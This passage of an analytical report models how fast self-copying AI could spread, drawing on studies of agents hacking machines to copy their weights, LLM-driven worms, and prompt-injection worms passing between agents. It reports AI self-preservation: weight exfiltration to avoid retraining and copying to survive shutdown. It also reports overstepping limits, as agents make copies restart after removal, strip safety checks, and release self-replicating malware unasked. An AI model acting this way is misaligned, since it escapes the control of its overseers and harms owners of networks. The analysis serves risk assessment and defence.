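Many of the failures look fixable. Air and colleagues write that runs that failed after the break-in typically failed because the agent filled its context window, the text it can consider at once, or because a file transfer timed out. They used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task. A harness built for replication could probably get higher success rates from the same models.

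### Copies that copy themselves again

R requires copies that can themselves replicate, so Air and colleagues saved successful replicas of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran them against new targets with different flaws. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19 percent in the first round, which used the original model, 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third.

| Round | Took full control of the target | Working copies as a share of those | Overall success |
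|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 30% | 19% |
| Second | 94% | 9% | 9% |
| Third | 96% | 7% | 6% |

The replicas were no worse at hacking, and the later targets seem to have been easier to enter, but far fewer break-ins led to a working copy. This may be because a machine that an AI has set up is a worse base for the next copy than one that people have prepared. For example, files may be in odd places or software only partly configured. The targets also changed from round to round, so the test cannot isolate the cause. If replicas inherit a messier set-up, a success rate measured on the first copy will overstate R.

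In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine. Each agent then broke into the next machine through a different flaw, installed a copy of itself, passed on the prompt and started the new agent. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes each according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

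If Qwen3.6-27B succeeds against a third of targets and each copy gets one try, three successes in a row should happen about 4 percent of the time. The run is therefore good evidence that a chain is possible and of how long one takes, but not of how often a chain would succeed. It could not have shown growth either. Each copy had exactly one target, so R could not have exceeded one however well the model performed. (The next section turns to experiments on wider spread, including a worm built in Toronto.)

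Palisade's public simulator removes the limit of one target per copy. It uses the measured times and success rates but assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours in the simulation, which is a doubling every 53 minutes. That total matches 16 rounds of attempts in which each copy has an 81 percent chance of success and no copy is lost.

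Palisade calls this an upper limit, and it is a very loose one. In the tests, Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model that succeeded 19 percent of the time. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen copies at its own rate, and these spread at theirs, the same 16 rounds would produce about 65 copies instead of 13,000. A population of Opus agents would need Opus's weights, which none of the agents had.

### Soft targets

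Security experts doubted that these results would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He saw value in the research but expected much less frightening results at a company with even medium monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the work as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He also said that a full language model is much harder to copy around a network than a small worm. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model's files total about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size can look suspicious.

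Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They told reporters that real networks often have stronger protection (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). In their paper, they list firewalls and intrusion detection among the defences the targets lacked, and concede that real web applications rarely expose server logins in this way. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution was the copying, not the break-in, and that hacking ability is advancing on its own. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

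The researchers answer the question of file size by saying that large transfers and new model servers are routine wherever people do machine learning. The agents also used several transfer methods, so defenders have no single pattern to look for. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from a public website instead, without anyone suggesting it, so the attacking machine didn't have to send any large files.

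This answer is reasonable for servers that can run the model, because a transfer of 119 gigabytes is more likely to be normal there. It would stand out on an ordinary company web server, but such a server usually could not run the model anyway. The owners of servers that can run it could still notice an intruder another way, because a working copy keeps expensive processors busy.

O'Reilly's point about monitoring is harder to answer, because monitoring lowers R in two ways. It stops some attempts, and it shortens the lifetime of the copies made by the rest. If it cut success per attempt from 33 to 10 percent and the mean lifetime from ten days to three, the part of R that comes from theft would fall by 91 percent.

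The success rates probably understate what later models could do on the same targets. Opus's success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and the newest commercial model tested came out in March 2026. Higher scores on these targets would not tell us how later models would do on defended ones, since a nearly perfect score on an easy target leaves no room to measure further progress.

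### What success per target adds to the formula

Palisade measured only one input to the stolen acquisition rate, the success rate per attempt. Every target was usable, with suitable processors, enough disk space and a planted flaw, and the prompt told the agent where to find the flaw. Air and colleagues write that finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable processors is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

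We can work out how quickly a copy would need to find such servers. Suppose a copy spends a time S looking for a usable target, attacks it for 50 minutes, succeeds with probability p, and then starts looking for the next. If its mean lifetime is L, then

R = L × p / (S + 50 minutes)

The table shows the longest search time that still gives an R of one if the copy buys no computers. The 33 percent rate is for Qwen3.6-27B, and the 6 percent rate is for the third-round copies of the larger Qwen model.

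| Mean lifetime | Longest search at 33% success | Longest search at 6% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 42 hours |
| 10 days | 3.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 day | 7 hours | 36 minutes |

If copies last ten days and a third of their attempts succeed, each has to find a usable target about every three days to replace itself. Copying time hardly matters in that case. If Qwen could copy itself in 25 minutes instead of 50, each copy would have only 25 more minutes to search for a target. Copying speed becomes important only when defenders remove copies within hours.

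The calculation assumes that a copy works on one target at a time and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. An agent attacking several machines at once could spend longer on each search and still replicate as quickly. The calculation also assumes that failures have no consequences, although a failed break-in might lead investigators back to the machine it came from. Then a copy with a low success rate would also have a short life, and the 6 percent column would be too favorable to the copy.

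Air and colleagues compare their copying time of 30 to 60 minutes with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people can respond. That holds only where there are enough targets. At 50 minutes per attempt, a copy with ten days to live has time for 288 attempts, and at 33 percent success R would be 96. If it finds just one usable target in those ten days, R is about 0.33. (Later sections cover how many computers could run a copy and how quickly defenders find intruders.)

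### Copying without being asked

In nearly all of these tests, the agents copied themselves because researchers told them to. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This suggests that spontaneous attempts are not common, but they could still happen rarely. If a model tried to copy itself in one session in a million, a few thousand test runs would almost certainly include no attempts, but ten million sessions of ordinary use would include about ten.

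Researchers have provoked attempts at self-replication by constructing situations that favour it. In one trial of the Fudan study, the agent copied itself to another server after reading that a new version would replace it and that its own system would shut down permanently. The researchers did not mention replication in the instructions, but they did ask the agent to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes during the upgrade, and copying itself was one way to do that.

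Air and colleagues recount stronger examples. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a computer cluster. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control. These results help identify what can trigger an attempt, but they don't measure how often such triggers arise in normal use.

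Researchers disagree about what keeps AI systems from replicating. When the AI Security Institute announced *RepliBench* in April 2025, it suggested that the main barrier might be capability rather than motivation. A year later, when models were much more capable, Air and colleagues thought that current systems might still lack a lasting motive to replicate. They expect this to change as companies train agents to pursue longer-term goals, because an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish its work.

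Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which an ordinary task led to something close to replication. Three agents running the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software on a shared machine, using different programming languages. None knew at first about the others. Over four hours, agents based on every model tested came to treat the others as saboteurs and retaliated. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and released malware that Anthropic describes as self-replicating. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

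Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98 percent of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked the others out. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. In some truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic's account describes the spread of scripts, not of model weights or new running agents, so the AI population did not grow. The experiment is better evidence that agents can release self-copying code without being told to than that they want to multiply.

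A tendency to replicate unasked would mainly affect how many rogue lineages begin. It may not matter much afterwards, because a parent can pass its goal to its copies. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each copy of Qwen received the original prompt from the one before, so only the first instance would have had to start replicating without being told to. Someone who wanted to release a self-replicating AI could prompt the first instance too.

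## Experiments that follow the spread over several generations

To learn about R, researchers have to give each copy several possible targets and follow its descendants. Palisade's chain gave each copy only one target. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues used several in June 2026 with a worm directed by a language model (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Other groups have estimated R for malicious instructions that pass between AI agents already running. Such instructions are much easier to copy than the worm.

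### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that represented office servers, workstations and small connected devices. They planted at least one known type of weakness on every machine. Their worm was an AI agent that used an open-weight model from 2025 to examine each machine and choose how to break in, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods. The model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

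On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working agent on 20.4 of them. Copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average, and for seven in the deepest runs.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a machine | 954 | |
| Correct weakness found | 785 | 82% |
| Full control | 346 | 44% |
| New agent running | 306 | 88% |

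About 32 percent of attempts produced a new running agent. Qwen3.6-27B had almost the same success rate in Palisade's tests, but it also had to move a whole model. The Toronto agents only had to install the agent software, and Guan and colleagues gave them purpose-built tools after earlier versions kept making errors.

The worm's success rate varied widely between machines. It succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest machine and in one of 54 on the hardest, so its average success rate fell as the easy machines ran out.

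Three machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these weaknesses, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The share of computers the worm can use can therefore rise as well as fall, because each newly published weakness makes some well-maintained machines usable again until their owners install the patch.

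### Reading R from a family tree

Dividing the number of new copies by the number of copies that could have made them is a poor way to calculate R for a finished family tree, because the result is always just below one. Every copy except the founder has exactly one parent, so births always number one fewer than copies. The average run had 21.4 copies, including the founder, and 20.4 births, which gives 0.95. A worm that took over a million machines would give 0.999999. The average of 0.97 for the self-renting servers in an earlier section comes from the same calculation.

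We could instead assume that every generation was R times the size of the one before. If five generations add up to 20.4 copies, then

R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ = 20.4

and R is about 1.5. Applying the same method to single runs shows how crude it is.

| Run | Machines in the family tree | Generations | R if every generation grew equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 12 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Largest | 27 | 5 | 1.6 |
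| One of the two deepest | 24 | 7 | 1.3 |

The run that spread least has the highest estimated R, because a few long, thin branches can add generations and lower the estimate even if the worm infected more machines in total.

A better method is to count children only for the early copies, which had time to replicate and free targets. In a hypothetical run with generations of 1, 3, 5, 6, 4 and 2 copies, the average over the whole tree is 20/21 children per copy, or 0.95 again. But the nine copies in the first three generations had 14 children, an average of 1.6. Guan and colleagues drew the tree for each run but published no table of children per copy, so we cannot do this calculation for their worm.

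Even that count would not give R for a real network. Nobody removed any copies, so no line could die out, and a copy's lifetime was the time left until the end of the week. Every machine could reach every other, each had a planted weakness, and none had security software to stop the worm. On the other hand, there were only 33 machines, so a successful copy soon had few targets left.

### What the speed of spread adds

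The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly. Reaching half the network took about five days. If that means 16 or 17 new copies, there were about nine copies on average over those five days, and each started about 0.36 new ones a day. Assuming the same linear growth, the rate was about 1.2 a day on the first day, when there were few copies and many easy targets. Over the last two days it was about 0.1.

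These are acquisition rates, like K for the Code Red worm, and multiplying them by a mean lifetime gives R. To hold R at one, defenders would have had to remove copies after an average of about 19 hours on the first day, 2.8 days over the first five days, or ten days at the end of the week. The first-day figure is the closest to what is needed for a basic reproduction number, but it is also the least certain because it depends on growth having been steady from the first hour.

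Growth was not exponential, which it would have been if each copy had kept reproducing at the same rate. One reason is that agents reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and late copies may have had no easy targets left. Another possible reason is that all 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors, which limited each run to about ten simultaneous requests to the model, however many copies there were. A worm running on captured processors would gain computing power as it grew, but it would probably start more slowly.

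### Agents that borrow a model

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install its model on captured machines that had a suitable processor, and to let agents on smaller devices query it there. Five of the 33 machines represented such hosts. But the researchers did not have enough processors to equip them in the 15 main runs, so all the reasoning ran on the shared pool. The main runs therefore do not show a population that supports itself on stolen processors.

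A separate test makes this plausible. The agent had administrator access to the five hosts, this time with real processors, and set up both the model and a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). When the new agent could rely on the shared pool, the success rate was 94 percent.

An agent without its own model is not a complete copy in the sense used here, because it cannot act once it loses its connection to one. The worm took control of stand-in hosts 56 times in 15 runs, or 3.7 times per run. At a success rate of 69 percent, it would have made about 2.6 complete copies per run, compared with 20.4 agents. A set-up error protected one of the five stand-in hosts in ten of the runs, and without it the estimate might have been nearer three.

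The smaller devices still affect growth, because an agent on one can break into a machine that does have a suitable processor. The section on the formula covers this case of two kinds of host. Guan and colleagues write that losing any single processor would not stop the worm, since agents would redirect their requests to another. But if defenders found and shut down every machine that ran the model, the agents on all the other devices would stop too.

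### An accidental test of removal

In one further run, left out of the main results, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut the agents down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

The shutdown cut the population to a single copy but did not lower R, because the passwords still worked. If defenders had changed them, the surviving agent would have had to break into each machine again. Defenders can miss a few copies if they also close the way in, but otherwise they have to find and delete every one.

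The agents sometimes made removal harder without being told to. In two runs, an agent set up a new copy to restart automatically after a shutdown. On several other occasions, a faulty safety check stopped a new copy from starting, so its parent removed the check from the copy's code and then started it successfully. If later generations inherit such an edit, it raises R for the whole lineage. The agents did not breach the network's real containment, which was outside the machines they controlled.

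### Instructions that spread between agents

A malicious instruction can also spread without a break-in. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to save instructions in its own settings, including one to pass all of them on.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success if the agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful test action after restarting, and passed the instructions on. The success rate ranged from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5.

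Zhang and colleagues then projected how the attack would spread among 40,000 agents, assuming that every infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. Multiplying five contacts by the success rate gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle, which they label R0. They also give a second figure, which allows for owners who clean a share c of infected agents in each cycle. With a success rate of p,

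R = ln(1 + 5p) / −ln(1 − c)

The numerator is the rate of new infections and the denominator is the removal rate.

| Quantity | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success per contact | 40% | 84% |
| New infections per cycle | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| R with 5% cleaned per cycle | 21 | 32 |
| R with 50% cleaned per cycle | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The figures of 2.0 to 4.2 are for one cycle. The figures of 21 to 32 are for the whole time an agent stays infected, which is about 20 cycles when owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. Only these lifetime figures are reproduction numbers as this report defines them.

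The R of 21 is calculated with a logarithm, which assumes that growth is continuous and that newly infected agents can infect others within the same cycle. Each agent then needs a lower infection rate to produce the same overall growth. If new agents had to wait for the next cycle, R would be 40 to 84, with the low end equal to twenty cycles at 2.0 infections each.

All of these values assume that an infected agent keeps meeting new agents, about a hundred over its infected life. If an agent contacts only the same five agents every cycle, its R cannot exceed five, even if nobody ever cleans it. The success rates also allow up to three attempts per contact. With a single attempt, they were 22 to 62 percent, which would give 1.1 to 3.1 new infections per cycle.

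In the model by Zhang and colleagues, frequent cleaning alone can prevent infection across the ecosystem if owners clean at least 67 percent of infected agents per cycle for Kimi and 81 percent for Minimax, although the paper concludes that it cannot. Those rates may be unrealistic, but the required rate is lower when agents have fewer contacts. With one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 63 percent and half of infected agents cleaned per cycle, R is 0.7.

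The projection also does not separate harm from spread. When the researchers blocked agents from running commands outside a short approved list, the harmful test action never succeeded, so the overall success rate fell to zero. Yet about 70 percent of agents still passed the instructions on, which at five contacts would mean 3.5 new infections per cycle. Calculating R from harm would therefore wrongly suggest that the attack had stopped. An isolation setting that prevents an agent from permanently changing its own settings did stop the attack, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had it switched on.

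The spread that Zhang and colleagues observed directly was much smaller than the projection. They followed 90 chains in which each agent could infect the next, for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.1 to 4.8 steps when the instructions were passed on as a fixed file or web page, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write them out again, because the wording became vaguer and less commanding. They expect slower spread in real chats, where people may notice strange requests and other messages take up some of an agent's attention.

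### R early and late in an outbreak

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures R from simulated outbreaks instead of assuming a number of contacts. Each person in a simulated workplace or social circle has an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants are connected only through the documents their users exchange. A malicious document can make an assistant save an instruction to its memory and copy it into documents it creates later, which other assistants then read.

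The largest simulations had 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three malicious documents at the start. The researchers ran three such settings with each of four models. When an assistant became infected, they attributed the infection to the last document it had read that was one of the original three or came from an infected assistant. They then grouped assistants by when they became infected and counted how many others each one infected.

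| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k | Assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | Very large | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 90–100% |

Grouping by time avoids the problem with finished trees. Of the 318 infected assistants, 32 were among those that held a malicious document at the start, so the 318 could have infected an average of no more than about 0.9 others each, while the early group averaged 1.66.

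The early estimates rest on only 19 to 30 assistants per model. Kimi's estimate is high largely because one assistant infected 19 others. Without that assistant, it would be 1.4. The estimates for the later group are probably too low because some of those assistants had little time to infect others before the run ended.

Even the early figure may be below the basic reproduction number. The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was ten steps, and by step 20 the attack had reached 28 to 43 percent of assistants. The early group therefore did much of its spreading when many of its contacts were already infected. In the simplest epidemic model, an outbreak with an R0 of 1.66 that starts with three of 30 assistants infected would reach about 73 percent of them. The attack reached 88 percent on average, which would require an R0 of about 2.3 in that model.

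The simulations were too small to show sustained exponential growth. At R = 1.66, three founders would produce generations of about 5, 8 and 14, which together with the founders make up all 30 assistants. The number infected in the simulations rose almost linearly, by about one every two steps. The ten-step generation time mainly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant a task, and a step has no fixed length in hours.

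Limited contact with infected documents slowed the spread more than assistants' resistance to the message did. In smaller simulations with the same models, an assistant that read an infected document adopted its message 69 to 100 percent of the time, but only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. Finding usable targets is probably also the main limit on the spread of full copies.

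### Superspreaders and documents that outlast them

The most prolific 20 percent of infected assistants caused 69 percent of the infections in these simulations, and 53 percent infected nobody. Some of this unevenness arises because assistants infected late had no time to infect others. Among assistants infected by step 30, the top 20 percent still caused 62 percent of infections, and 43 percent infected nobody.

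Across all models, the dispersion k was 0.79, where a small k means that a few cases do most of the spreading. With this k and an R of 1.66, a single founder's line would die out about 64 percent of the time. Results varied too much between models to treat 0.79 as a constant. No assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna infected more than three others, while the three biggest spreaders overall infected 19, 16 and 12. Each of those three wrote the most widely read documents in its run, so screening such documents first could prevent a large share of infections.

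One document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. It caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run, 14 directly and the rest through the assistants it had infected. Another line of infection stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't remove the documents it has already written, and reading one can infect it again. Similarly, a backup or disk image containing an AI's weights and start-up software could restart the spread of full copies if somebody restored it after a clean-up.

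The researchers measured these values of R using an attack they had tuned separately for each model. Finding a version that worked took 109 trial runs and less than $2 in model fees for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The attack also relied on an outside server, which restored the full wording of the instructions each time an assistant created a document. In a separate test on another model without the server, infected assistants left the instructions out of 32 percent of documents at the first step and about 65 percent at the next two. Blocking the server would weaken every line of infection at once, much like closing an account that pays for a whole population of rogue copies.

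### From one exposure to a chain

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* models how often an agent goes rogue on its own separately from how readily it follows another agent that already has. Its R, given in the section on the formula, is the number of handoffs per rogue session multiplied by the chance that a recipient goes rogue.

In the paper's 20 simulated tasks, an agent received the unfinished work of another model that was about to take a prohibited action, along with the message "Continue". Four models took the action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks and 10 to 90 percent when asked directly to do harm.

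If those percentages were a recipient's chance of going rogue, R would reach one at 2.5 handoffs per rogue session for the most resistant model and at just over one handoff for the least resistant. But the test measured whether recipients did harm, not whether they passed the plan on. AgentWorm's results show that an agent can spread instructions without acting on them, and the reverse is also possible. The low rates on normal tasks are also imprecise, since zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

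Whether the next model acts also seems to depend on how much of the plan it receives. When the researchers truncated the unfinished work, one model took the prohibited action in 6 of 22 cases where the remaining text included a complete command, and in none of the 38 cases where it did not. A chain could therefore break because a message arrives incomplete, even if every recipient is susceptible.

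The paper was partly a response to reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board. That number is not enough to calculate R, because agents may have followed others to the board, found it independently, or received the same clue in their tasks. To trace the spread from one agent to the next, investigators would need to know what each agent had read before it joined.

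### From copied text to copied weights

An R of 1.66 or even 32 for a malicious instruction is weak evidence about whether a population of full AI copies could grow. The instruction is only text, and almost any agent that reads and writes for other people could host it, since that agent already has a model, a computer and an owner who pays for both. A rogue AI that copies its weights has to find or buy a suitable host for every new copy, move a large model there and get it running.

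Removal also works differently for infected assistants. An owner can delete the text from an assistant's memory, and the company that provides the model can filter the text for all its customers at once. Neither step would shut down a hidden server running its own copy of an open-weight model. Infected assistants may be easier to clean, but defenders cannot simply switch them all off, because their owners have a reason to keep them running.

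Spreading text could still add to the number of AI systems if it told each agent to obtain a server and install a model there. Some of the goals tested in the document study include repeatedly running software that an attacker chooses. An agent infected this way could create full copies, and each full copy could send out more of the text. A complete analysis would treat infected agents and full copies as two kinds of host, because together they could grow in number even if R for full copies alone were below one.

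The Toronto worm is closer to a self-copying AI, because it has to break into each machine and, on some of them, install its own model. A more informative version of the experiment would put the model on the captured hosts, add machines without planted weaknesses, and have defenders remove copies throughout the run. Researchers could then record each copy's parent and when the copy started and was removed, and count the offspring of the early copies over their whole lives.

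## Which computers could run a copy

An ordinary worm is small enough to run on almost any computer, but a copy of an AI needs a host with enough memory to hold its weights, a processor fast enough to use them and a connection that can deliver a very large file. If the AI steals its hosts, it also needs a way to break into them. Only computers that meet all these conditions count towards the usable share.

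Estimating each condition separately and multiplying is risky because the conditions may be related. Suppose 10 percent of reachable computers are large enough to run a copy and 10 percent are easy to break into. If size and security were unrelated, the usable share would be 1 percent. But owners tend to guard expensive machines better. If only 1 percent of the large computers are easy to break into, the usable share is 0.1 percent, and the part of R that comes from theft is a tenth as large. The worst-protected devices are often cheap ones with little memory, so the usable share depends heavily on whether an AI could run on those.

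### Memory for the weights

The memory that a model's weights take up is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually release models with 8 or 16 bits per parameter. People who run them on small machines often round the parameters to 4 bits, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters needs 26 × 4/8 = 13 GB, more than three times the memory of a 4 GB television box.

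| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Example of a host that could hold them | Time to upload at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Single-board computer with 4 GB | 7 minutes |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Laptop with 8 GB | 1 hour |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | Gaming graphics card with 24 GB | 3 hours |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | One data-centre processor with 80 GB | 14 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven such processors | 5 days |
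| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 32 such processors | 23 days |

These figures are minimums, because the operating system and the text the model is working on also need memory, and real files can be larger than the formula predicts. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 on a 4 GB computer. That model has 1 billion parameters and takes up 768 MB. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Palisade tests needed two processors because it used about 8 bits per parameter.

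The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi-K2.5, have about a trillion parameters and need a full data-centre server. Nolan reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion, and that models this large have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. A stolen copy running elsewhere would be outside the developer's control, but it would still need several expensive servers with fast links between them.

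The upload times assume that the parent sends the weights over a home connection. A copy of an open-weight model can instead have the new host download the weights from a public website, as some agents did in the Palisade tests. This is not possible for a stolen model whose weights have not been published.

### Speed

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the processor has to read all the parameters the model uses to produce it. Gemma4-26B-A4B, another Google model, uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it runs several times faster than a model that uses all of them. It still needs memory for all 26 billion, because the next token may use different ones.

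Hosts with enough memory can differ greatly in speed. *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that a Qwen coding model generated 190 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. When Anthropic's researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B over 15 television boxes, it generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At those speeds, the boxes would need about eight hours to generate what the card generates in a minute, though the comparison is rough because the models are different.

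This matters more as models improve, because some of the improvement comes from longer chains of reasoning. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes 43,000 tokens per task on a widely used set of benchmarks, compared with 26,000 for its predecessor, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Writing 43,000 tokens takes four minutes at 190 tokens a second and 31 hours at 0.39. The predecessor's 26,000 would take 19 hours at the slower speed. A small model that became as capable as GLM-5.2 by reasoning for longer would therefore have a lower acquisition rate on slow hosts than expected from its test scores.

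### Anthropic's study of household devices

In October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the most direct study so far of replication on cheap hardware. They divided replication into finding a target, taking control of it, setting up a model there and spreading from the new host. Setting up a model on an unfamiliar device can be hard because the AI has to choose software that works with the processor, find compatible versions of everything and resolve errors specific to that machine.

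Zhou and Freeman tested this step by giving a 9-billion-parameter model nine types of hardware, and it got a model running on eight. According to a Chinese account, 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), the types ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, to a Mac and a computer with an RTX 4090 gaming card. An ordinary worm runs only on the types of machine its author prepared it for. An AI that can work out the set-up itself can run on a larger share of computers, provided it can get into them.

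In another experiment, each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the code, software environment and short notes that the previous one left. The first generation completed the set-up in 45 percent of attempts, and after six generations the rate was between 61 and 84 percent. Help from a stronger model made little difference, because the small model often did not produce useful questions.

The gain from notes is large enough to raise a lineage's R above 1. If R is 0.6 at a 45 percent success rate and nothing else changes, it rises to 1.12 at 84 percent, but only to 0.81 at 61 percent. In the Palisade tests, by contrast, success fell from one round to the next. Notes would help most in a population that spreads over thousands of identical computers, and less whenever it reached a new kind of device.

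Zhou and Freeman bought fifteen off-brand Android television boxes, which had 4 GB of memory and cost about $55 each. They connected the boxes and gave each one a piece of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Each box passed its intermediate results to the one after it, and the last box produced the next token. This showed that a group of cheap devices can run a model too large for any one of them. Zhou and Freeman set up the boxes themselves, so the demonstration did not include replication.

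The test of spread used a separate network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with a firewall blocking access to the internet. An AI agent started on one machine with instructions to find the others, copy the necessary files and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28 to over 99 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-Coder-Next did not set up a working model on any machine.

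GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices and ran on a separate server, although Zhou and Freeman's post and the press coverage both describe the test as replication. It installed the much smaller Llama3.1-8B instead, as the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) explains in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*. After the test software checked that Llama was answering requests, it launched an agent on the new machine, and GLM-5.2 directed that agent too. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread from all eight machines. None of them held a complete copy in the sense that matters for R, because Llama never had to produce the next installation.

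### The objections

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiments had shown no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He noted that Anthropic's own test software launched the AI programs, that the prompts explicitly told them to spread and that the targets required no login. He said the whole experiment was "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, read Anthropic's post more sympathetically, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

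Zhou and Freeman had already conceded several of these points in their post. They describe the results as an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing login, mention the separate server, and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their headline claim is a forecast that small models *may* be months away from replicating on such devices.

Kurtzer is right that the network test did not show self-replication, because the model that did the work was not the model that moved. He is also right about hacking, but this matters less here than it would for well-guarded servers. 林 cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks that found some real television boxes ship with the same kind of entry point open, and that criminals already use it. The objection about agency concerns the number of founders, not R.

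All three smaller models failed completely under the same favourable conditions, so the experiment was not so easy that any model would pass. This makes the result more informative, but it also counts against the idea that models small enough to run on household devices could spread at the time of the study.

### What it costs to split a copy

Dividing a model among 15 boxes solves the memory problem but makes the copy more fragile. Suppose each box lasts 30 days on average before its owner unplugs, resets or cleans it, and that boxes disappear independently. The copy then loses its first box after an average of 30/15 = 2 days. If the copy stops working when any box is lost, 3 percent of copies last a week, compared with 79 percent of single boxes.

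Spare boxes help if each can take over any piece. With five spares, the copy lasts until it has lost six of its 20 boxes, which takes an average of

30 × (1/20 + 1/19 + 1/18 + 1/17 + 1/16 + 1/15) = 10.4 days

A copy with 15 spare computers has twice as many as it needs, but it lasts 22 days, which is less time than a single computer lasts on average.

A copy could instead keep replacing the boxes it loses. It would need a new one every two days just to stay alive, and another 15 to make a second copy. It is easiest to work out R by counting boxes. If each copy obtains b boxes a day and replaces losses at once, then

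R = b × mean lifetime of a box / boxes per copy

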